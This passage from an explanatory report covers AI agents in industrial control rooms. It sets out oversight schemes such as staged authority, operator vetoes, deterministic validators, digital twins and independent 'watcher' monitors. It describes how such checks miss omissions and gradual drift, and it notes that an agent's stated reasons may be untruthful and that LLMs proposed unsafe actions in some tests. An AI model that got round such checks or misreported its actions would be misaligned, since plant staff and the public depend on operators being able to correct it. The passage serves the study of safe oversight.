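The first two averages are compatible because they cover different events. If another pilot had also produced five forecasts with an average warning of 4 minutes, the average for all ten would be 8. The range of 10 to 18 minutes covers one kind of disturbance, so it does not conflict with either average. Ford's figure is harder to accept, because warnings that average 12 minutes cannot all be 10 minutes or less. He may have applied the figure for all the pilots to a single site.

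These times are also hard to measure. If the operator acts on a warning and the alarm never sounds, nobody can observe how early the warning came. Automation World refers to alarms that "would have normally occurred", which suggests that some of the times are estimates.

Even the shorter times would be useful. If the reflux drum is half full when its distillate pump stops, and the level rises by 2 points a minute as before, the 80% alarm sounds after 15 minutes and leaves the operator 10 minutes before the drum is full. A warning 12 minutes before the alarm would arrive when the level was at 56% and give the operator 22 minutes. A warning 5 minutes before the alarm would give 15 minutes.

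Ordinary code would work as well for a steady rise like this one. A learned model is more useful when the first signs are spread over several measurements that each look normal. Hams says the alerts at TotalEnergies warn of disturbances in the steam supply before they happen and have prevented trips of the coking unit. If so, the agent is doing something that single alarm limits do badly. Operators would also want to know the shortest warning they can expect, which they can't work out from an average.

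### Ruwais: an agent that corrects upsets

Borouge makes plastics at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. In June 2025 it and Honeywell set out to build an AI-driven control room there. *Borouge and Honeywell to build AI-driven control room at Al Ruwais*, in Arabian Business, described it as the first of its kind for a petrochemicals company. After trials that year, Borouge announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept in live production. According to Ford, an agent there found and corrected abnormal situations by itself, with minimal operator oversight. He says this is the furthest any Honeywell customer has gone towards closed-loop operation.

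The two companies' announcements do not specify which unit the agent ran, what it measured, what it could change, or how many abnormal situations it met. The best guide to these details is Experion Cognition, which Honeywell introduced in June 2026 with Ruwais as its demonstration. It combines several agents. One looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted but trigger no alarm because they still read within normal limits. Another uses machine learning on historical data to detect unusual combinations of upstream and downstream measurements. A third follows fixed rules.

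A small language model turns written procedures into instructions the system can carry out. Where no procedure exists, an engineer answers questions from the system, which builds one from the answers. Hams stresses that the model does this work beforehand, and that the plant's experts verify every situation before operators can use it. The software normally runs on its own computers at level 3, with no internet connection, and Honeywell keeps it separate from the basic control layer so it can update one without disturbing the other.

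Control gives one example of a change the system may make without asking, which is to replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. Suppose the drum's level sensor freezes at 50% while the flow meters show 6.1 kmol/h more liquid arriving than leaving. A full drum holds ten times what accumulates in an hour, so the true level rises by 10 points an hour. The controller still receives 50% and does nothing. An agent that adds up the flows would calculate 60% after an hour, notice that the sensor disagrees and pass the calculated level to the controller, which would then open the distillate valve.

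This may be the most persuasive case for an agent that acts. The fault is easy to miss, the correction is small, and an operator can undo it. But if the meter on the incoming flow of 153.2 kmol/h reads 1% wrong, the calculated level drifts by about 2.5 points an hour, or 30 points over a twelve-hour shift. The calculated value is therefore good enough to use only while a technician repairs the sensor, and the operator needs to see that the value is calculated and when the substitution began. Honeywell says that the new displays follow its existing rules for the operator's workspace. Control's account does not mention how the displays mark a substituted value.

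Borouge says its results from Ruwais "indicate the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, reduce downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. These are projections, and Borouge does not define efficiency or give the measurements behind them. "Up to 20%" also sets only an upper limit, so an efficiency gain of 2% would be consistent with it.

In November 2026, the company still described the same figures as potential, according to *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM. By then Borouge was part of a larger group, Borouge International. The group plans to extend a different AI-enabled system, which optimises ethane crackers, to its plants around the world, but it named no further site for Honeywell's agents.

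Honeywell had promised to start selling Experion Cognition in the third quarter of 2026. In October it launched a related product for refineries, Forge Plant Cognition, starting at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria. Honeywell estimates the benefit there at more than $60 million a year before installation costs, but does not guarantee the estimate.

### Authority in steps

Ford proposes that plants introduce an agent in stages rather than take such figures on trust. The agent begins by observing the process and warning the operators, who can see whether its warnings and recommendations match what the plant is doing. If they do, the organisation gives it more responsibility within defined boundaries, and eventually lets it carry out some actions itself. At each stage, the organisation has explicit rules for what the agent may recommend, what it may execute, and when people or the existing automation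 take precedence. Operators have to know what the agent is responsible for and what information it uses.

At the drum, the agent might only report in its first year that the distillate pump has stopped. In the second year, it could prepare to start the standby pump and wait for the operator to click. Later, it might start that pump without being asked, while the operator still decides whether to cut the feed to the column, since an unnecessary feed cut loses production and an unnecessary pump start does little harm.

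This is the most attractive part of the case, because the plant can stop at any stage and nobody has to decide in advance how much to trust an agent. Yokogawa similarly extended control from one section to the next at Fadhili. Hams suggests starting with fixed rules and adding machine learning as data accumulate. Forge Cognition, which Honeywell (2026) launched in October mainly for buildings, has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and operators can override it at any time.

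The method depends on whether success at one stage is evidence about the next. Ford treats Port Arthur and Ruwais as points on a single progression, but they involve different tasks at different plants. Five events are a very small sample, and forecasting them in Texas is little evidence that an agent in Abu Dhabi will choose the right correction. The same problem arises within one plant if engineers replace fixed rules with a learned model, because the good record was achieved with the rules.

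An advisory stage can also make an agent look more reliable than it is, because operators ignore bad advice and the plant runs well even when some recommendations are wrong. To learn from that stage, someone has to record every recommendation that operators reject and work out what would have happened if the agent had acted on it. Ford does not discuss this, and he gives no threshold for promoting an agent or rule for demoting one after a mistake, although a plant could write both into its own procedures.

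According to his title, operators will decide how much authority AI gets. In the article, he also writes about how much responsibility an organisation is willing to give AI, and he expects that AI may soon be capable of handling more. Operators and the people who set staffing levels may want different things from an agent. Honeywell advertises that Experion Cognition can widen each operator's scope of responsibilities, so if the people setting staffing levels considered only the gains, a plant might have fewer people on hand when it needed to move an agent back a stage.

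Other suppliers cite the same shortage of experienced people but want operators to stay in charge. Emerson (2026) attributes the need for its new power and water plant agents to workforce changes and information overload, but promises that operators "always retain command". Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy writes in POWER that experienced operators are retiring faster than they can pass on what they know. His company supplies control systems for Yggdrasil, an offshore oil and gas development whose owner hopes one day to start production with a single button, but Koch still wants human operators to have the final authority.

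## The case for keeping the operator in charge

People who want to keep the operator in charge agree that experienced operators are scarce, but they don't think closed-loop agents are the remedy. Operators gain experience by running the plant, so they lose that practice when an agent takes over the work. On this view, an agent may inform, warn and recommend, but a person should decide on any action that could hurt someone or damage the plant.

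### What automation leaves for people

The classic argument for keeping the operator in charge comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be, even though engineers expected automation to make plants depend less on their operators. She was writing mainly about process plants, at a time when control computers followed fixed rules.

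Lisanne Bainbridge argues in "Ironies of Automation" that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates every task that can be specified and leaves them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties and often little support for them. Most of these duties consist of watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong with the process, so the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge concludes that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Automation tends to provide the reverse, because manual skill fades without use. For example, to raise the level in the reflux drum by hand, a practised operator closes the distillate valve a little, waits, and reopens it just before the level reaches its target. An operator who is out of practice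 closes it too far, overshoots, and then overcorrects. The level swings up and down, and the operator can't tell whether the cause is a fault or their own corrections.

Operators who rarely control a process by hand also get worse at diagnosing its faults. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge thinks operators learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

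Operators can quickly lose practice at handling upsets once an agent takes over most of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has one upset a week and five crews, so that each crew deals with about ten a year. If an agent handles 95% of the plant's upsets, the crews are left with the 2.6 a year that it could not handle, and each crew meets one about every two years.

Besides skill, the operator needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The high-level alarm on the reflux drum leaves ten minutes to respond, and an operator who has been watching the process rather than steering it has to spend part of that time catching up.

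### Why watching is not enough

According to Bainbridge, operators can't keep up just by watching closely, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail.

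Ordinary control can also hide a fault. Suppose the drum springs a leak of 5 kmol/h. The level controller cuts the distillate flow from 73.2 to 68.2 kmol/h, and the level stays where it was. As the leak grows, the controller keeps compensating until the leak reaches 73.2 kmol/h and the distillate valve is fully shut. Beyond that point the controller can do nothing more, and the level starts to fall. An operator who watched only the level would see nothing wrong until then. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to monitor the variables they control for unusual movements, and to fail in ways people can see. A closed-loop agent that can adjust several loops could hide a fault for longer.

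Bainbridge's most serious objection is to making operators check the computer's decisions. Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, then ask a person to confirm that those decisions are right. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a poor test of its output. Bainbridge calls this checking an "impossible task". She recommends making the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

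That remedy is harder to apply to learned models. An engineer could look up the rules of a 1983 control computer, but a neural network has no such rules. An LLM can offer an explanation in ordinary language, which the older computers could not, but the operator has to judge whether it is right.

The argument also suggests that an agent that only advises does not solve the problem. Bainbridge writes that operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. An operator who spends a year clicking "approve" may learn little despite formally making every decision. If her premises are right, keeping operators in charge means giving them real control and diagnosis to do. For example, a plant might ask the operator for a diagnosis before showing the agent's, when time allows.

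Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is five pages long and relies on small studies, reasoning and a few anecdotes. In one, managers at a plant had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The logic is strong, but experiments are needed to establish how fast skills fade in a modern control room.

### The advice of nine agencies

Government agencies have since taken up several of these concerns. On 3 December 2025, nine security and cyber agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They use "operational technology" to mean systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including industrial control systems.

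CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners warn that operators who depend on AI may miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills to run equipment without it. The agencies recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, which at the drum might mean sending someone to look at the pump.

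They also warn that false alarms from AI distract operators, add to their mental workload and can lead to further errors. Plants should know how an AI's false alarms compare in number with its true ones. This matters because faults are rare. Suppose an agent checks the drum every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and a fault is present at ten of those checks. The agent detects 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm at only 1% of the other checks. The share of its warnings that are true is then

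$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 8750} = \frac{9}{96.5} \approx 9\%$$

An agent that gives a false warning in only 1% of normal cases would still send about ten false warnings for every true one, and operators would soon learn to ignore the agent.

The agencies worry that people cannot easily diagnose, correct or audit a system whose decisions they can't follow, so the plant may take longer to recover from a failure. They recommend exploring tools that make AI decisions easier to understand, but consider it an open question whether such tools are adequate for industrial plants.

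The agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. Problems can escalate before the operator notices them. If an AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human involvement. They also expect human involvement to keep people trained for emergencies, which is close to Bainbridge's argument.

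The agencies are firmest about LLMs, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can fabricate plausible but false answers. Safety here means only protection from physical harm to people, property or the environment. The statement would therefore rule out using an LLM to decide whether to trip a column, but not to draft a maintenance plan. Starting the standby pump at the drum is harder to classify because it both restores production and prevents an overflow into the flare line.

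The agencies still expect AI to make plants more efficient, improve decisions and cut costs. They work through a fictional case in which an AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. But they tell plants to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, and to make sure they can fall back on conventional automation or manual operation.

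The advice to "limit" active control is voluntary, and the agencies do not say how much is too much. They also cite no tests for their statement about LLMs. More reliable models would weaken their argument about fabricated answers but not their argument about lost skills, because people rely more on a system that rarely fails.

### A line that engineers write down

Rathwell's position is more conditional. In PERA's article on AI interfaces, he warns that taking control away from the operator can have serious consequences, because operating procedures evolved so that operators could always intervene. He doesn't require a person to make every decision, but he wants engineers to choose the line of automation deliberately and document it during design, as they would a piping diagram.

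He distinguishes two such lines. One marks how far machines such as conveyors and packaging equipment replace people's physical work, and the other how far control and information systems replace their decisions. Each can lie anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, and a plant may place them differently at each level of its architecture. It might let an agent schedule production, where a mistake costs money, but not change the column pressure. He thinks the lines matter because most operating problems and errors occur at the interfaces between people and machines.

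After startup, any shift of a line has to go through management of change, the formal review a plant requires before altering equipment, software or procedures. This would affect the gradual approach that Ford recommends. Suppose an agent at the drum has spent a year preparing to start the standby pump and waiting for the operator to click. Letting it start the pump without that click would take one change to a software setting, but in Rathwell's terms, the change moves the line. Someone would have to consider what happens if the agent starts a pump that a technician is repairing, and would have to update the procedure and the training. Without the review, the plant's documents would still list starting the pump as the operator's task.

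He also sets a minimum for any agent that acts. It must tell the operator "after the fact" what it did and why. If the agent raises the reflux from 80 to 84 kmol/h and condensation stays the same, the level controller has to cut the distillate from 73.2 to 69.2 kmol/h. An operator who sees only the falling distillate flow may suspect a leak. A useful notice would give the time, the old and new values, and the reason:

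> 14:02. Reflux raised from 80 to 84 kmol/h. Distillate purity was falling towards its limit.

Requiring an agent to notify the operator and state its reason is a much weaker safeguard than requiring approval. It works for small changes that the operator can reverse, but a notice helps little if the agent has already tripped the feed or if twenty notices arrive at once. The stated reason may also be wrong. Rathwell suggests that operators may need an estimate of the probability that an agent's answer is correct "or even truthful", and he wants independent software to monitor the agents and report unusual actions to people.

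He does not expect operators to remain everywhere. Some optimisation systems already perform better than most operators can, he writes, and future plants making rocket fuel on the moon will probably have no staff on site. Staffing has fallen sharply over the decades, but this remained manageable because the change was slow enough for procedures and training to adapt. He worries that AI may change the work faster than that. His view is therefore consistent with a plant designed from the start to run without people, but not with one that loses its operators' role through a series of software updates.

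### What European law would require

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, with suitable human-machine interface tools. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

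- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action, so a closed-loop agent could comply if the operator can follow what it does and stop it. Stopping an agent differs from stopping a machine because the process keeps running. When the drum's agent stops, vapour still condenses at 153.2 kmol/h, so a safe state would have to include ordinary controllers taking over with sensible setpoints.

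Bainbridge's argument exposes a gap in the duty, because being able to override a system is of little use to an operator who has lost the skill to do better. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, makes the related criticism that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In a control room, the plant determines much of that context, since it decides how many alarms each operator handles and how often operators practise.

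Many agents in process plants may fall outside Article 14. For infrastructure, the Act covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil refining and chemical production are not on that list. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, the organisation using the system must also be one that its government has designated as a critical entity under a separate directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one power station but not at another.

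"Safety component" is also a narrow term. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined it in July. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the recitals, a system has no safety function if it is intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or automation. An agent sold only to save steam would therefore have no safety function, but it might still qualify as a safety component if its failure could overfill the drum.

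The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page show where the boundary may lie, although the accompanying guidelines were still a draft in early September 2026.

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
| Detection of anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports decisions about critical functions |
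| Warnings of outages, sent to grid operators who decide what to do | No | It is one precaution among several and does not act by itself |
| Prediction of maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently of it |

The two electricity examples are hard to tell apart, since in both cases software finds anomalies and a person decides. The Commission seems to distinguish them by how heavily safety depends on the system, so an advisory agent that adds to a full set of alarms would probably not be subject to the duty. If the plant later removed those alarms, the duty could apply.

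The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* describes another way an agent can become high-risk. The agent must be a safety component of a product covered by listed EU product laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The rule could cover some equipment at refineries and chemical plants. For machinery, the Omnibus moves the detailed requirements into the EU's machinery regulation.

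No plant has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duty was due to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, it now applies from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier that sells an agent before the relevant date and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore avoid the duty for years.

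### When the operator makes things worse

A serious objection to keeping the operator in charge is that a person who intervenes in a reliable system can do harm. Bainbridge herself supplies much of the evidence. An out-of-practice operator may make a stable process oscillate. She also cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another study, people left most of the work to the computer when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy and had the least time to check.

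Some arithmetic shows when a veto is worth having. Let *p* be the share of an agent's actions that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong actions that the operator stops, and *f* the share of right actions that the operator stops by mistake. If a wrong action costs *C*<sub>wrong</sub> and blocking a right one costs *C*<sub>block</sub>, the veto helps only when

$$p\,d\,C_{\text{wrong}} > (1-p)\,f\,C_{\text{block}}$$

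Suppose the agent is wrong once in 100 actions, and the operator catches 80% of its errors but blocks 2% of its correct actions. In 10,000 actions, the operator prevents 80 errors and blocks 198 correct actions. The operator's veto is worthwhile if an error is more than about two and a half times as harmful as an unnecessary block. If the agent improves to one error in 1,000 actions, the operator prevents only 8 errors and blocks about 200 correct actions, so an error has to be about 25 times as harmful for the veto to be worthwhile.

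The objection is therefore right about small, frequent corrections. Operators shouldn't have to approve each movement of the distillate valve, and they have never approved every movement a level controller makes. The objection is much weaker for rare actions with severe consequences, such as feeding a column whose outlet may be blocked, where an error could easily cost thousands of times more than a delay. A sensible version of the case for keeping the operator in charge requires the operator's approval for such actions.

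Some failures leave no time for approval. Bainbridge accepts that a failure which develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. Where the process can safely wait several minutes, she thinks a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. For failures between these extremes, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. Safety instrumented systems already follow this logic by tripping the process automatically, so keeping the operator in charge does not require a person to approve a trip when pressure becomes dangerous.

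The values of *d* and *f* also depend on practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if managers reject this, giving them simulator training. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she would train people in general strategies rather than specific responses. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) are more sceptical in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, where they apply her idea of a solution that makes the problem worse to the field's own reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

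Hands-on practice also reduces the savings from using agents. If operators at a unit like Fadhili's ran it themselves for one hour of each 12-hour shift, and did as well as they had before the agents were installed, the plant would lose about a twelfth of its savings. A 10 to 15% reduction in steam use would become roughly 9 to 14%. The loss would be larger at first if the operators' skills had declined.

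## The case for agents that act only through fixed checks

Operators would have little time for anything else if they had to approve every action an agent took, but the plant would depend on the agent's judgement if they approved none. Some engineers want to avoid both problems by letting the agent propose any action and using conventional software to pass only the proposals that satisfy rules written in advance. This software is deterministic, meaning that the same proposal under the same conditions always gets the same answer, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than an LLM.

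Some suppliers hold a similar view. In a keynote at the Automate trade show, covered in OEM Magazine's *Siemens*, two Siemens managers named "fail-safe validation against simulations" as one of three foundations for industrial AI.

The checks don't depend on the agent following instructions, so the limits they enforce still hold if it ignores them.

### One pump start, check by check

Suppose the distillate pump on the reflux drum stops at 14:00, when the drum is half full. The level rises by 2 points a minute, as before. At 14:02 an LLM agent proposes starting the standby pump at a fixed flow of 120 kmol/h. The numbers below are invented, but the kinds of check come from published designs.

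1. The agent submits its proposal on a form with fields for the equipment, command, value, unit and reason. It has no other way to act on the plant.
2. Software checks the format and rejects anything that does not fit the form. In the design of Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a digital twin, which is a digital model kept in step with the plant, sits between the LLM and the equipment and accepts only output in a fixed structure.
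3. Software checks the limits. The standby pump exists, its inlet valve is open, and nobody has locked it out for maintenance. But its maximum flow is 100 kmol/h, so the software rejects the proposal and returns the reason. The agent tries again with 95.
4. The digital twin simulates the new proposal. The drum's balance becomes 153.2 − (80 + 95) = −21.8 kmol/h, so the level falls by 0.6 points a minute. If the pump starts at 14:05, with the drum at 60%, the level is back at 50% by 14:22. The plant's rule is that it must get there within 30 minutes without passing 80%, so the proposal passes.
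5. The plant's written rules require approval for pump starts, and the operator approves this one at 14:05. A small setpoint change might go straight through.
6. The DCS starts the pump. Its own interlocks can still block the command, and software confirms that the flow meter reads 95.
7. A log stores both versions of the proposal, the readings behind them, the result of each check, the approval and the outcome.

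The format check is the weakest of these. It would have accepted most of the wrong-direction commands in the tests by Hofmann and colleagues, because 10 and −10 are both valid numbers.

The validator in *From Detection to Action* applies a longer list of rules. It checks that interlocks stay satisfied, that the process recovers quickly enough without overshooting, and that no valve moves too fast or too often. It then approves the action or sends it back with the name of the check that failed. If the agents find no acceptable action in the time allowed, control passes to a safety fallback.

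### Keeping the LLM away from the controls

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) builds this separation into a four-layer framework called Autonomous Action Execution. The LLM works only in the Monitor layer, which can observe the plant but cannot change it. Deterministic software in the Verification and Execution layers makes the safety-critical decisions.

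Other software prepares the LLM's reading matter by turning control-system states, measurements, procedures and piping and instrumentation diagrams into text. The Verification layer also uses the piping diagram, but as a network that a program can search. For each proposal, it checks four things:

- whether the named equipment exists, since an LLM might invent a third distillate pump;
- whether the equipment can be operated at all, which rules out a command to open a level sensor;
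- whether the proposal is consistent with the equipment's fail state, such as the position a valve takes when it loses power or air;
- what the action would affect downstream.

A list of forbidden actions for each scenario supplements these checks.

Schall tested the framework on five synthetic scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman process, which Alhazmi also used, and the others were a polymer reactor and a dryer. In one test, Schall wrote 43 proposals to see whether the validation layer would catch deliberate errors, and it caught every error of the kinds it was designed to catch. In another test, with 50 runs, LLMs proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario, and the layer again caught every invalid proposal in the categories it covered.

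A model that proposes something unsafe in 70% of runs plainly needs a check. But the result also shows how much would then depend on that check. Let *p* be the share of runs with an unsafe proposal and *c* the share of unsafe proposals that the checks cover. The share of runs in which an unsafe action reaches the plant is

$$p\,(1-c)$$

If the checks catch 99% of unsafe proposals, an agent that makes such proposals in 70% of runs (*p* = 0.7) will get an unsafe action through in 7 of every 1,000 runs, compared with 1 for an agent that makes them in 10% (*p* = 0.1). The agent's reliability therefore matters unless coverage is complete. Schall's tests do not measure coverage (*c*), because they count only the errors that the checks were written to find. Anyone deploying the checks would also need to know how many sound proposals they block, since checks that rejected everything would also catch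 every error.

Schall carefully limits the claim to the covered failures. The conclusion also concerns LLMs in advisory systems, which makes it more modest than the name Autonomous Action Execution suggests.

### Rejecting a plan and asking for another

A rejected proposal is useful if the agent can learn from the rejection. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested this in the first of two case studies in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*. The second, on temperature control, mainly concerns speed.

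They used finite state machines, which list the states a system can be in and the moves allowed between them. For the drum, "pump stopped" might lead to "standby pump running" or "feed cut", and "standby pump running" might lead to "normal". A plan that jumped straight from "pump stopped" to "normal" would be invalid because that move is not on the list.

The LLM received such a list and proposed a path from a faulty state to the normal one. A program followed the path one move at a time. If a validator found an invalid move, a reprompting agent added this information to the next request. The LLM had up to five retries.

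Vyas and Mercangöz generated the machines at random, with 4 to 25 states and 4 to 300 allowed moves. They report a total of 180 machines in their abstract, but their results cover ten sizes with 20 machines each, or 200 in total. The table shows their success rates converted to numbers of machines.

| Model | Valid path at the first attempt | Valid path within five retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 186 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
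| GPT-4o mini | 168 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 106 of 200 | 122 of 200 |

All three models date from 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but the difference in how the models used feedback is more interesting. Retries repaired every failure by the two OpenAI models but only 16 of Llama's 94. Vyas and Mercangöz found that most retries went wrong because a model returned a path that the validator had just rejected.

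The task did not need an LLM, because an ordinary search program always finds the shortest valid path through any such machine. GPT-4o's paths were up to half a move longer on average. The machines also included no pumps, liquids or temperatures, so "valid" meant only that each move was on the list. The study is much stronger evidence that a validator can correct a planner than that the planner should be an LLM.

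After the fifth retry, the program in this case study selected the last path whether or not it was valid. For Llama, that would mean accepting 78 invalid paths. The paper's general design is safer because it hands control to a conservative fallback or a human operator.

### Trying the remedy on a simulated plant

*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) adds a physical simulation to the checks. The test plant is a simulated mixing module in which three tanks fill with liquid and then empty, one after another, into a fourth. A pipe clogs, and the right response is to run the central pump at higher power. The LLM had to recognise the fault from sensor readings and propose settings for the pump and valves. The digital twin tried out these settings, and a script checked them before they went to the simulated plant.

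The team described the module to the LLM in three ways and counted how many of 15 expected actions it got right.

| Description of the module | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 15 correct, 1 retry | 13 correct, 6 retries |
| State machine and piping diagram | 14 correct, 5 retries | 13 correct, 9 retries |
| Simulation code | 12 correct, 6 retries | 12 correct, 10 retries |

Plain text worked best for GPT-4o and also took the least computing. However, the counts are small and come from one fault on one module, and Gill and colleagues acknowledge that a process plant needs higher reliability.

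Of the 14 errors, 11 were omitted pump actions and three were wrong valve settings. A check on proposed actions can't catch an omission, because there is no proposal to reject. An agent that does nothing while the drum fills breaks no rule, so the ordinary high-level alarm has to stay.

The study's control loop had the same flaw as the state-machine test. According to the text, a safety system takes over when the retries run out, with a shutdown or manual intervention. In the published algorithm, however, the program sends the current action to the plant anyway. This did no harm in a simulation, but in a real plant the check would only delay a rejected action, not block it.

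The same research groups corrected this in *From Detection to Action*. In its tests on a simulated reactor, a deterministic fallback takes over after five failed retries, and the team counts that run as a failure even if the plant stays in operation. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o mini in 23. On the mixing module, now with five kinds of fault and ten runs of each, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in all 50 and GPT-4o mini in 41. (The published totals of 60 and 51 seem to include ten runs without a fault.)

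The hardest reactor fault was a cooling valve stuck almost shut. GPT-4.1 mini found a safe set of setpoints in all ten runs, usually after about two retries. GPT-4o mini succeeded in four, and retries did not help in the other six. The team concludes that validation and retries can correct occasional errors but can't make up for a model that doesn't understand where the fault is. The monitoring software identified the fault for the agents, so these tests did not cover diagnosis.

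### Why the trip system stays separate

Checks on an agent's proposals do not replace the safety instrumented system (SIS). IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in process plants, requires enough separation between the SIS and ordinary control that a fault in the control system cannot compromise a safety function. This separation matters because the risk reductions from two protections multiply only if the protections fail independently.

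Suppose that the drum's control fails dangerously once in ten years, and that the trip fails on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that one control failure in 20 also disables the trip, perhaps because both use the same level sensor. The frequency becomes

$$0.1 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01) \approx 0.006 \text{ per year}$$

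or about once in 170 years. A small connection between the two systems has made the accident six times as likely.

An agent with permission to write to the SIS would be such a connection. Koelemij argues that process safety starts from the assumption that every actor can be wrong, so an autonomous system should never be both optimiser and protector. He would bar AI from changing trip settings or shutdown logic, and from suppressing or bypassing a safety function. At the drum, the agent could request a different level setpoint, but the high-level trip would have its own sensor and logic, and the agent would have no way to alter them. The trip would still work even if the agent and all the checks on it were wrong.

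The SIS acts only at dangerous limits, and an agent can do a lot of damage before the process reaches one. Koelemij worries about sequences of changes that are each acceptable but become unsafe in combination. Suppose the checks allow the agent to change the reflux by up to 5 kmol/h at a time, and it adds 2 kmol/h every hour. After an eight-hour shift, the reflux has risen from 80 to 96 kmol/h. If condensation stays the same, the distillate has fallen from 73.2 to 57.2 kmol/h, even though every change was well within the 5 kmol/h limit.

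Independent software that reports unusual actions would help here. Rathwell calls it a "watcher" in PERA's article on AI interfaces and notes that plants have used such systems with conventional control and optimisation for decades. A watcher at the drum could compare the reflux with its value at the start of the shift and send a message when the difference exceeds 10 kmol/h, which would happen in the sixth hour.

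To be independent, the watcher has to read the flow meters itself rather than rely on the agent's log. It also needs a definition of "unusual", which Rathwell does not give. If the definition is too broad, the watcher will add to the false alarms that operators already deal with. Because the watcher only reports, someone still has to act on what it finds.

### What the checks let through

The pump start described earlier passed every check but contains a serious mistake. The agent asked for a fixed flow of 95 kmol/h. That brings the level back to 50% by 14:22, as the rule required, but nothing then reduces the flow to the normal 73.2 kmol/h. The level keeps falling, and the drum runs empty at about 15:45. A 30-minute simulation ends too early to show this. The engineer who wrote the rule was thinking about overflow, and should also have required the agent to hand the flow back to the level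 controller.

A low-level alarm would probably give the operator time to correct this mistake, but others could still get through, because a check catches only what its author thought to specify. *From Detection to Action* acknowledges that a digital twin can test actions only against faults that somebody has already modelled. Those are also the easiest faults to write procedures for, so the checks are weakest where an agent's flexibility would be most valuable.

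Retries can make gaps more dangerous. Suppose that a flawed proposal has a 2% chance of slipping past the checks. If the agent makes six flawed proposals in a row, and each has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.98^6 \approx 11\%$$

Feedback may push the agent towards a correct answer, but it may also lead it to a wrong one that happens to pass the checks. Plants therefore have a reason to allow only a few retries.

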